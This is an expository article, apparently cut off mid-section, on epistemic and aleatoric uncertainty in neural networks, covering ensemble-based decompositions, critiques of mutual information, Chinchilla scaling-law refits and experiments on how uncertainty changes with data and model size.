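# How epistemic uncertainty in trained neural networks changes with data and model scale

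## What is epistemic uncertainty in a neural network, and how is it measured?

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from what the model has not learned. Someone who knew the true process behind the data would have no epistemic uncertainty, but would still face aleatoric uncertainty because the outcomes themselves vary. Engineers and statisticians drew this distinction long before machine learning researchers adopted it. It now guides practical choices in work on neural networks, such as which predictions to pass to a human, which examples to label next and which inputs to reject as too unlike the training data.

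*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. Her uncertainty about whether it will rain is then aleatoric, because it remains even though she knows the odds. On another day she may estimate the chance at 20% but be unsure of that number because she has little data. Her doubt about whether 20% is correct is epistemic, and more records would reduce it.

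### From an input to a probability

A neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers, called weights, that are fitted to examples. An image classifier passes pixel values through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce one score per class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. A language model does the same with tokens (words or pieces of words) as its classes, so it outputs a probability for each possible next token.

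Entropy summarizes such a distribution in one number, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a 90/10 prediction has 0.325, and a prediction that puts all its probability on one outcome has 0.

To score a prediction against what happened, researchers mostly use the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that gives rain a probability of 0.9 loses 0.105 nats if it rains and 2.303 if it stays dry. Suppose the true chance is 0.7. The model then loses 0.765 nats on average. A forecast of exactly 0.7 would still lose 0.611 nats, which is the entropy of the weather itself. The other 0.154 nats are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the model, the price of using the wrong probabilities. The same sum holds for any truth and any model:

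expected log loss = entropy of the truth + KL divergence from truth to model

The entropy term is the irreducible loss, and the KL term is the reducible loss. By 2015, researchers were interpreting these terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively, according to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026).

Calibration is a weaker requirement than low reducible loss. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence come true. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't help distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

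Measured epistemic uncertainty also depends on where the inputs come from. In-distribution inputs come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution inputs come from a different one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a model that learns a sine wave from points between −π and π and then predicts values outside that range. Its predictions there are wrong, but its error band also widens. This widening is desirable but not guaranteed. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) notes that whether an estimator reports more uncertainty under such a shift depends on the method.

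### Where the line falls

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. A die roll looks random to anyone who records only the result, but a model that tracked the die's exact motion could predict it. Haußmann and colleagues use this example to show that "irreducible" usually means irreducible for a given class of models. Quantum measurement is an exception, because on the standard theory no richer model would help. In weather forecasting, adding a barometer can likewise make some aleatoric uncertainty reducible.

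Epistemic uncertainty also has several sources. The training run may have stopped at one of many possible solutions, the dataset may be small, the network may be unable to represent the truth, or the inputs may come from a domain that the training data never covered. More data of the same kind directly addresses only the small dataset. This matters for any claim about scale, because adding data and enlarging the model address different sources.

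### Splitting the total

A single network outputs one probability vector per input, and that vector doesn't show whether the network has learned the probabilities well or is guessing poorly. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) states that a predictor with one distribution has zero epistemic uncertainty by construction. Researchers therefore usually measure epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several models that all fit the data.

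Three calculations then give the standard decomposition. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, also known as predictive entropy. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric term. The total minus the aleatoric term is the epistemic term. In symbols, for M members with predictions p₁ to p_M and average p̄:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The last sum is the mutual information between the predicted outcome and the choice of member. It measures how much one would learn about the outcome, on average, by finding out which member made the prediction. It is zero if all members give the same prediction.

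Take two ensembles of two members each, both predicting rain.

| Ensemble | Members' probabilities | Average | Total (nats) | Aleatoric (nats) | Epistemic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Unanimous | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both ensembles forecast a 50% chance, so that number alone cannot distinguish them. In the divided ensemble, the members are fairly confident but contradict each other, so more than half of the total uncertainty counts as epistemic. In the unanimous ensemble, every member forecasts 50%, so all of the uncertainty counts as noise in the weather. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists this split between epistemic uncertainty and noise as standard for choosing which data to label next, abstaining on doubtful inputs and detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

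### Getting several predictions from one dataset

In principle, the several predictions should come from the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability distribution over all possible weights given the data. To compute it, one starts with a prior distribution over the weights, multiplies it by the probability of the data under each setting of the weights, and rescales the result to add up to one. Nobody can do this exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practitioners use approximations. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compares most of the common ones.

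A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. The copies end at different weights, so their predictions differ most where the data constrain them least. Each copy needs a full training run, so ensembles usually have five or ten.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step and is normally disabled when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the same input through the network many times, each time with different units switched off.

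The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It fits a Gaussian distribution around the final weights, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it stays flat. Each set of weights sampled from this distribution gives one prediction.

Variational inference approximates the posterior over a network's weights with a distribution from a simple family, typically one with a mean and a variance for every weight. Training adjusts the distribution's parameters to minimize its KL divergence to the true posterior.

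Markov chain sampling takes a guided random walk through the space of weights, spending time in each region in proportion to the posterior probability there. The weights saved along the way serve as samples. With enough steps, this method approximates the posterior more closely than the others, but it takes a lot of computation. In some experiments, Rosso and colleagues sampled only the first layer or two of a network and kept the rest fixed.

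### Objections to the decomposition

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept that total uncertainty can be split into these two terms but dispute that the terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a learner has seen no data and treats every chance of rain between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. This second-order distribution (a distribution over probabilities) is the textbook picture of complete ignorance, so one would expect nearly all the uncertainty to be epistemic. The formula assigns only 0.19 nats to the epistemic term, which is the mutual information, and 0.50 to the aleatoric term. The epistemic term reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats for a learner that is sure the chance is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 and considers the two equally likely, even though this learner has ruled out every value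 in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

They also doubt that the aleatoric and epistemic terms should add up to the total uncertainty. The aleatoric term is estimated from the learner's current beliefs, so the learner's ignorance affects the estimate. Their experiments support this. They trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on two image datasets, using from 1% to 100% of the available training images. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty began high and fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in the test images doesn't depend on the number of training images.

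The contamination also appears at a larger scale. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes. The aleatoric and epistemic terms ranked images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set, but they estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45.

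Part of the problem is the small number of ensemble members. If five members each put all their probability on one of two classes, the epistemic term can only be 0, 0.50 or 0.67 nats, depending on how the members split. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that with N members, the epistemic and aleatoric terms constrain each other whenever the aleatoric term is below log(2)/N, which is about 0.14 nats for five members. Confident networks produce many predictions in that range, so the measured epistemic share depends partly on how many networks were trained.

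*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least four ideas: how uncertain a prediction is, how much that uncertainty would change with more data, how accurate the model is, and how scattered the data are. It argues that the epistemic term is only an estimate of how much the predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data, and can be a bad one. The paper shows this with models simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation, where the error at small sample sizes could only come from the model simulating future data poorly. It proposes starting instead from a decision and its loss function. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of a decision-maker who acts as well as current beliefs allow (entropy for log loss, variance for squared error), and the reducible part is how much that loss is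 expected to fall after more data from a stated source.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information, arguing that it captures how much further data could reduce predictive uncertainty, so long as training responds to new data in a roughly Bayesian way. Even Bickford Smith and colleagues find that it picks better examples to label than predictive entropy does. They suggest that it tracks what the next observation would reveal about the weights more closely than it tracks the long-run effect of more data, and the short-run effect matters more when choosing data. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, treat the rival measures as approximations to a single quantity, the cross-entropy between the predicting model and the true one. The approximations differ in which model makes the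 prediction and in how they approximate the true model, so the best choice depends on the task.

Alamri and colleagues answer the objections about ignorance similarly, arguing that properties Wimmer and colleagues demand of any measure follow from choosing a particular loss. They also report a 2026 defence by Sale (a co-author of the original critique) and colleagues, who hold that the split is sound once one specifies whether the data, the input features or the class of models may change. An experiment by Alamri and colleagues illustrates why this matters. On a problem with known true probabilities, networks with only one or two hidden units still overestimated the uncertainty after training on 20,000 examples. Wider networks removed the excess, but anyone who varied only the amount of data would have attributed it to noise.

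The two camps disagree less than they seem to. An uncertainty estimate can rank inputs well enough to choose training data and still be a poor measure of how much a model has left to learn. The critics' case is strongest on questions about scale, because answering them requires measuring the amount of uncertainty, not just ranking inputs by it.

### Four quantities under one name

Authors who report that epistemic uncertainty rises or falls may be talking about any of four things.

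Reducible loss is the average KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's predicted distribution. It is the closest measure of what the model has failed to learn. Computing it directly would require the true probabilities, so studies of scaling laws estimate it by extrapolation.

Ensemble disagreement is the mutual information described above. It is popular because it can be computed without knowing the correct predictions. For the same reason, its main weakness is that it misses errors that all members share.

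Posterior width is how widely the Bayesian posterior spreads over the weights, or over the functions that the weights compute. The two widths can differ greatly. For example, if a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, unlimited data will determine the sum but not the individual weights. The posterior over weights then stays wide, even though every sample from it makes the same prediction.

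Self-reported second-order uncertainty is a network's own estimate of how reliable its predicted probabilities are. Evidential networks, for example, output a distribution over probability vectors, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs a single vector. Whether training can make these estimates accurate is a separate question.

These quantities need not agree, as the two small ensembles show. If the true chance of rain is 0.95, the unanimous ensemble has zero disagreement but a reducible loss of 0.495 nats. If the true chance is 0.5, the divided ensemble has 0.368 nats of disagreement but no reducible loss, because its averaged forecast is exactly right.

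Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a case in which more data from the training region cannot reduce epistemic uncertainty. A hidden coin determines every label in region B, but all the training data come from region A, where the labels have nothing to do with the coin. The uncertainty about a label in B stays at 0.693 nats however much data is added from A. All of it is epistemic, and a single observation from B would remove it. Young also proves that when training drives every ensemble member to the same optimal prediction, their disagreement goes to zero while this uncertainty remains. The result is different for networks fitted to one fixed dataset, the closest match to an ordinary deep ensemble. Where the data do not determine the prediction, the variance between members is noise left over from their random starting weights, and its size depends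 on a training setting.

A finding about how scale affects epistemic uncertainty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the four quantities the researchers measured, on which inputs, and whether they added data or parameters. More data may lower the reducible loss on inputs similar to the training data but not on inputs from other distributions. As networks get larger, their agreement with each other may increase faster than their accuracy.

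## How much learnable error is left as models and datasets grow?

Reducible loss has been tracked the longest at large scale, because developers of language models monitor log loss closely. They predict it with neural scaling laws, formulas that describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. These formulas include a constant that scaling does not remove. If the constant is taken as aleatoric uncertainty and the rest of the loss as epistemic, estimates of the learnable share for one well-known model range from 6% to 12%, depending on who fitted the formula.

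### The formula

The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (mostly weights) on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the log loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are fitted constants. The terms with N and D are power laws, so multiplying N by ten always divides A/N^α by 10^α, which is about 2.2 because α is about 0.34.

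Hoffmann and colleagues derive the terms by comparing three predictors. An ideal predictor, which predicts with the true distribution of text, has loss E. The best possible network with N parameters has a loss that is higher by A/N^α. The network that training produces after one pass through D tokens has a loss that is higher by a further B/D^β.

Log loss is still exactly the sum of entropy and KL divergence when all three are averaged over contexts (the text before each token to be predicted). So if E equals the average entropy of the true next-token distribution, the other two terms of the scaling law must add up to the average KL divergence from truth to model, which is the reducible loss. The average entropy is a lower bound on the average log loss, but the value of E estimated by fitting a curve may not equal it.

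### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their unrounded constants were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The size term for Chinchilla is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392, or 0.085 nats, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849, or 0.142 nats. Together they make up 12% of the predicted loss of 1.92 nats.

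Those constants fit the data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colors of points in a published figure, refitted the same formula, and got constants that matched the data much better. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fit was poor because their optimizer had stopped too early, which happened because they had averaged the fitting error over runs instead of summing it. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, later refitted 217 of the runs, all below 10²¹ floating-point operations of training compute. The table applies all three sets of constants to Chinchilla and gives the results in nats per token.

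| Fit | Floor E | Size term | Data term | Reducible share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 12% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 8% |
| Czech and colleagues | 1.905 | 0.080 | 0.038 | 6% |

With each refit, the size term barely changes, the data term roughly halves, and the floor rises. The exponent β also rises, from 0.28 to 0.37 to 0.46. When the runs cover only part of the decline, a steep curve that levels off early at a high floor can look much like a shallow curve that is still falling toward a low one.

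The 12% figure can be dropped because its error has a known cause. Choosing between 8% and 6% is harder. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for the irreducible loss E, which is a fifth of the reducible loss their fit implies for Chinchilla. The newest fit extrapolates to more than 500 times the compute of its largest run, and fitting the logarithm of the loss instead of the loss itself lowers its estimate of E from 1.905 to 1.893.

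In all three fits, learnable error falls slowly with scale. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the size term takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes nearly seven times as many tokens. Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data would take a hundred times the compute and would reduce the learnable error from 0.157 nats to 0.069.

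### Reducible loss as missed information

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that a KL divergence, which is a penalty for using the wrong probabilities, measures ignorance if the model is calibrated. Let X be the context, Y the next token and q the model's prediction, which depends on X.

They assume full calibration: across all the contexts where the model makes a given prediction q, the next tokens occur with exactly the frequencies in q. The expected log loss then equals the average predictive entropy, because the outcomes follow the same distribution that the entropy formula uses. The average predictive entropy is also H(Y | q), the uncertainty of an observer who sees only the model's prediction. An observer who sees the context and knows the true process has the smaller uncertainty H(Y | X), which is the floor. Subtracting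 one from the other gives

reducible loss = H(Y | q) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | q)

The last expression is a conditional mutual information. It measures the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the model's prediction.

Their example of a model that is calibrated but has learned little is a unigram model, which ignores context and always predicts each token at its overall frequency. Suppose a language has two tokens that strictly alternate. The unigram model gives each a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.693 nats per token, all of it reducible because the true entropy is zero. On a sequence of fair coin flips, the same model would make the same predictions and have the same loss, but none of it would be reducible.

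If a model is not calibrated, its reducible loss also includes a calibration error, the average KL divergence from the observed frequencies to the predicted probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for this error by training corrections that take a model's prediction as input but not the context. On small character-level models they had trained themselves, the corrections recovered less than 1% of the estimated reducible loss. On 45 public language models, they recovered less than 0.34% of the total loss. The largest gain, for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, was about 0.6% of that model's estimated reducible loss. These figures are lower bounds, since a more flexible correction might recover more, but they suggest that far more of a pretrained language model's loss comes from missing information than from miscalibration.

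*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) provides a rougher check of calibration, which requires average predictive entropy to match log loss. The two matched closely at long contexts in three of the four models tested. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, had lower entropy than loss, a sign of overconfidence.

### How firm is the floor?

Nobody has observed E for natural text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte on web pages from August 2026, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. They capped the range at the lowest loss any model had achieved on the text, since E can't be higher than that. The range matters more as models improve. The largest models in one open family, Delphi, have 9.7 billion parameters and an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte, so their reducible loss could be anywhere from 0.112 to 0.186.

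The choice of formula can affect the estimated floor even more. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two scaling laws to the same training runs on program code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula gave one close to zero.

Even a single formula can fit the same training runs with different constants that give very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this comes from poor optimization, because the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But on synthetic data, estimates from two fits within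 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75. Uncertainty about the parameter count, N, seems to matter less. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counted Chinchilla's parameters in three different ways, and the key results held for all three.

Even a perfect estimate of E would apply only to one kind of text, one tokenizer and one context length. The floors in the worked example are per token, and Scheibner and colleagues report four to five characters per token for their models. At that rate, 0.317 nats per byte is roughly 1.3 to 1.6 nats per token, which is lower than the Chinchilla floors but comes from different text and different models. The kind of text makes a large difference. Chinchilla's total loss was 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.871 on film subtitles. The floor for the code must therefore be at most 0.337 bits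 per byte.

The amount of loss that is irreducible may depend on context length. Claude Shannon, who estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, thought it leveled off after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues repeated the exercise with language models and found that the loss per character on web text was still falling at about 10,000 characters. The loss on poetry was higher and did seem to level off, though they caution that differences between genres may reflect the models' training data. If the decline on web text continued forever, the entropy per character could approach zero.

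*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) models this decline as inference, with earlier tokens serving as data about hidden variables that govern the text. A longer context reduces uncertainty about those variables, but after one sentence even an ideal predictor is still uncertain about them. The scaling law includes that uncertainty in E, even though further reading would remove it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides E into a part that extra context can remove and a part that it cannot. Adding parameters or training data changes neither part.

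The reducible terms also depend on context. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes a theory in which loss falls during training because the model learns to use increasingly long stretches of context. Scheibner and colleagues saw this pattern in a model they trained. Its loss at short contexts soon came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. On this account, much of what a language model still has to learn is how to use distant text.

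### What the size term contains

Hoffmann and colleagues define the size term as the shortfall of a perfectly trained network with N parameters. None of their networks was perfectly trained, so this term is also an extrapolation, in this case to unlimited data. Separating it from the data term requires runs that vary N and D independently, and many model families don't include such runs. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted loss against size alone, Delphi had the largest exponent of the public families, at 0.313. Pythia, which used 300 billion tokens at every size, had the smallest, at 0.191. Some of Delphi's apparent gain from size must come from data, because its training data grew from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens as its models grew from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters.

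It is also an assumption that the two terms add. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proposes a law in which only the larger one counts:

L = E + max(A/N^α, B/D^β)

Under this law, a model that is short of data gains nothing from more parameters. Under the additive law it always gains something.

The size term also doesn't show how much of the error is common to all networks of a given size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a power law in N fits the whole reducible loss of a single network about as well as it fits only the part that remains after pooling several networks. The sum of the size and data terms is therefore a better guide to epistemic uncertainty than either term alone, but it is only as good as the estimate of E.

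### An experiment with a known floor

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, avoided extrapolation by building an artificial world in which they could compute the true probabilities. They used normalizing flows, which are networks that turn an image into a vector of random noise and can run exactly in reverse. Because the mapping f is invertible, it gives the probability density of any image x:

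log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant accounts for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around x.

They trained one flow per class on AFHQ, a set of about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then froze the flows and used them to generate new images. Each of the three flows gives a density for each image, and Bayes' rule with equal priors turns these densities into the probability of each class. They did the same for ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

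The average entropy of these class probabilities is the lowest cross-entropy loss any classifier can achieve on average. It is 0.012 nats on AFHQ, where even a perfect classifier would misclassify 0.23% of images, and 0.10 nats on ImageNet-64, where it would misclassify 4.03%. Khorasani and colleagues then trained ordinary classifiers on the generated images and measured their reducible loss, which is the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the predictions. The table gives this loss on AFHQ, in nats, for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer without pretraining.

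| Network | 100 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| ViT-B | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

With 400 times as much data, ResNet-18's reducible loss fell by a factor of six. ViT-B's started lower but fell only 11%. The task and the irreducible loss were the same for both, so the benefit of more data depended heavily on the architecture.

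Reducible loss can keep falling after total loss seems to flatten, because the floor dominates the total. Khorasani and colleagues stress this point, but these results aren't an example of it, since ResNet-18's reducible loss is still twice the floor at 40,000 images. Adding the floor gives total losses of 0.038 nats for ResNet-18 and 0.129 for ViT-B, which conflicts with the paper's statement that the two reach similar total loss.

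The fitted exponents are puzzling too. Khorasani and colleagues report that reducible loss on AFHQ falls as a power of the number of images, with exponents of 0.039 for ResNet-50, 0.032 for ViT-Base and 0.030 for both ConvNeXt and Swin. Only MobileNetV3's is much higher, at 0.135. ResNet-18's sixfold fall corresponds to an exponent of about 0.30, whereas with ResNet-50's exponent its reducible loss would have fallen by only 21%. ResNet-50 is a deeper version of the same design, and the paper does not explain why the two differ so much. On ImageNet-64 the exponents are smaller still, from 0.003 to 0.027 for the four architectures other than MobileNetV3. The decline there paused between about 2,000 and 10,000 images, and MobileNetV3's reducible loss rose before it fell. The experiment is good evidence that more data usually reduces what is left to learn, but weak evidence for any particular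 rate.

The generated AFHQ images are an imperfect substitute for real photographs, with only 56% to 69% of their texture variance. Their class probabilities also use a smoothing temperature of 500, compared with 1 for ImageNet. A temperature normally divides the log densities before Bayes' rule is applied, which makes the probabilities less extreme. If it was used that way here, the floor of 0.012 nats partly reflects the temperature and not just the flows.

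If the true probabilities are known, the reducible loss can also be calculated for each image. When Khorasani and colleagues used this measure to choose new training images on ImageNet-64, they needed 47.8% fewer labels midway through training to reach the same accuracy as when they used predictive entropy. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real data, so estimating this loss for individual inputs requires a substitute, such as a larger model's predictions or the disagreement within an ensemble.

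## Does measured uncertainty shrink as training data grows?

Most studies that vary the size of the training set track disagreement between several predictions instead of reducible loss, because measuring disagreement doesn't require an estimate of the floor. In simple statistical models, epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/N, where N here is the number of training examples. In neural networks it usually falls too, but the rate depends on the training method and on how researchers produce the several predictions, and with at least one training method uncertainty rises.

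### The textbook rate

Suppose someone estimates an unknown mean from measurements with Gaussian noise of variance 1, starting from a Gaussian prior that also has variance 1. The prior contributes 1 to the precision, the reciprocal of variance, and each measurement adds another 1, so the posterior variance after N measurements is 1/(N + 1). It falls from 1 to 0.1 after 9 measurements and to 0.01 after 99. A prediction of the next measurement has variance 1 + 1/(N + 1), where the first term is measurement noise that more data cannot remove.

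Bayesian linear regression extends this to predictions that depend on an input x. The model is y = θᵀφ(x) + ε, where φ(x) is a list of P features of the input, θ holds P unknown weights, and the noise ε has variance σ². The predictive variance is

σ² + φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

where S is the posterior covariance of the weights. To find how fast the second term falls, Rosso and colleagues start from the precision S⁻¹, which is the prior's precision plus ΦᵀΦ/σ². The matrix Φ has one row of features per training example, so by the law of large numbers ΦᵀΦ approaches NΣ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ. The prior's precision stays fixed and stops mattering, which leaves S ≈ σ²Σ⁻¹/N. The predictive entropy is then approximately

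½ log(2πeσ²) + φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x)/(2N)

For test inputs from the same source as the training data, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ averages exactly P, the number of features, so the epistemic term averages about P/(2N) nats after N training examples. With 10 features and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.005 nats.

The formula for S contains the inputs but not the observed values of y, so the posterior narrows just as quickly when the model is wrong. With enough data, someone who fits a straight line to a curve will become nearly certain which line is best, but the error from using a line instead of a curve will remain.

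### Getting the rate back from a network

The derivation also assumes that only one setting of the weights matches the truth. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, so the proof does not apply to networks. Replacing the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights restores the 1/N rate. The features are then the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and the Laplace approximation is very close to the regression above.

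Rosso and colleagues tried this with a network of 50 hidden units on Two Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents. As the number of training points, N, rose from 5 to 500, the curvature of the loss grew in proportion to N. Epistemic uncertainty approached the 1/N line for every prior they tried, across a 1,000-fold range of prior strengths.

Even in this simple case, the choice of uncertainty measure matters. The 1/N argument applies most directly to the variance of the scores that enter the softmax. For two classes, the paper's approximations imply that the mutual information is about ½π(1 − π) times that variance, where π is the predicted probability. The same variance therefore gives about 25 times less mutual information at π = 0.99 than at π = 0.5. If networks become more confident as they are trained on more data, their epistemic uncertainty as measured by mutual information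 will fall even if the variance of their scores stays the same.

### Image classifiers and modular arithmetic

In their main experiments, Rosso and colleagues trained ordinary networks on growing subsets of standard datasets and computed total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set. They trained convolutional networks (ResNets and the wider WideResNets) on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. They also trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-32, a lower-resolution version of ImageNet with about 1.2 million training images.

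Most of the results come from Monte Carlo dropout, with dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5 on the convolutional networks. Rosso and colleagues also used deep ensembles of 5 and 10 members, variational inference and Markov chain sampling. They fitted each measure of uncertainty with a power law, N^−γ, and concluded that all the methods produce power laws but with different exponents. The table combines results from the paper and a poster by Rosso and colleagues.

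| Setting | Training data | What happened as data grew |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, dropout | 12,500 to 50,000 images | Epistemic and aleatoric both fell, epistemic more slowly |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensembles | 12,500 to 50,000 images | Epistemic fell faster than with the other methods |
| ImageNet-32, vision transformer, dropout | 250,000 to 1.2 million images | Epistemic fell at the larger sizes, aleatoric did not |
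| Two Moons, small network, Markov chain sampling | 100 to 1 million points | Epistemic followed a power law, aleatoric leveled off |
| Addition modulo 97, small GPT-2, dropout | 5% to 90% of the dataset | All three fell, with a slight rise at the end |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, dropout with sharpness-aware minimization | Growing subsets | Epistemic rose |
| Phi-2 language model, Laplace approximation over adapters | Growing fine-tuning subsets | All three stayed flat |

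The evidence that uncertainty usually falls as training data grows is stronger than the evidence that it follows a power law. On the CIFAR datasets, each fit uses four training-set sizes that span only a factor of four, and many smooth curves look straight on a log-log plot over so short a range. The power laws for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also can't all be exact, because total uncertainty is the sum of the other two, and the sum of two power laws with different exponents is not a power law. But the discrepancy would be too small to see here. If the two parts were equal at the smallest training-set size and fell with exponents of 0.3 and 0.5, their sum would deviate from a straight line on that plot by about 0.2% at the middle of the range.

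The Two Moons experiment covers a much wider range of dataset sizes than the CIFAR experiments. A power law fitted to training sets of at most a few thousand points predicted the epistemic uncertainty at a million points well. Total uncertainty deviated from its power law as it neared the noise floor. But Two Moons has only two input dimensions, and the network was small enough to sample properly, so the result provides little evidence about whether the CIFAR fits would stay accurate over the same range.

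*Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) also found that average epistemic uncertainty in reconstructed CT scans fell as the training set grew. *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that a network that monitors structures under load had higher epistemic uncertainty when it was trained on fewer samples. A related quantity is how much the test loss varies between networks with different starting weights. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, by Elsharkawy, Kahn and Hooberman, found that the mean and variance of that loss followed scaling laws in training-set size for small networks that classified handwritten digits or estimated particle energies.

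### What a shallow exponent means

A power law with a small exponent can describe uncertainty that falls forever and yet hardly falls in practice.

| Uncertainty falls as | Left after 10 times the data | Data needed to halve it | Data needed to reach 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^−1 | 10% | 2 times | 100 times |
| N^−0.5 | 32% | 4 times | 10,000 times |
| N^−0.3 | 50% | 10 times | 4.6 million times |
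| N^−0.1 | 79% | 1,024 times | 10²⁰ times |

If epistemic uncertainty on familiar inputs shrank at the textbook rate, anyone with a large dataset could ignore it, but if it shrinks as N^−0.3, a lab that has already used most of the available data cannot expect to halve it again. The exponent therefore matters more than whether a scaling law exists, and no theory yet predicts it for deep networks. Rosso and colleagues report that the exponent varies unpredictably with design choices, so practitioners would have to remeasure it for each new combination of network, dataset and method.

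### "Aleatoric" uncertainty that falls with data

On CIFAR-100 with dropout, measured aleatoric uncertainty fell faster than epistemic uncertainty as training data grew. Wimmer and colleagues had already seen epistemic uncertainty affect the aleatoric estimate in this way.

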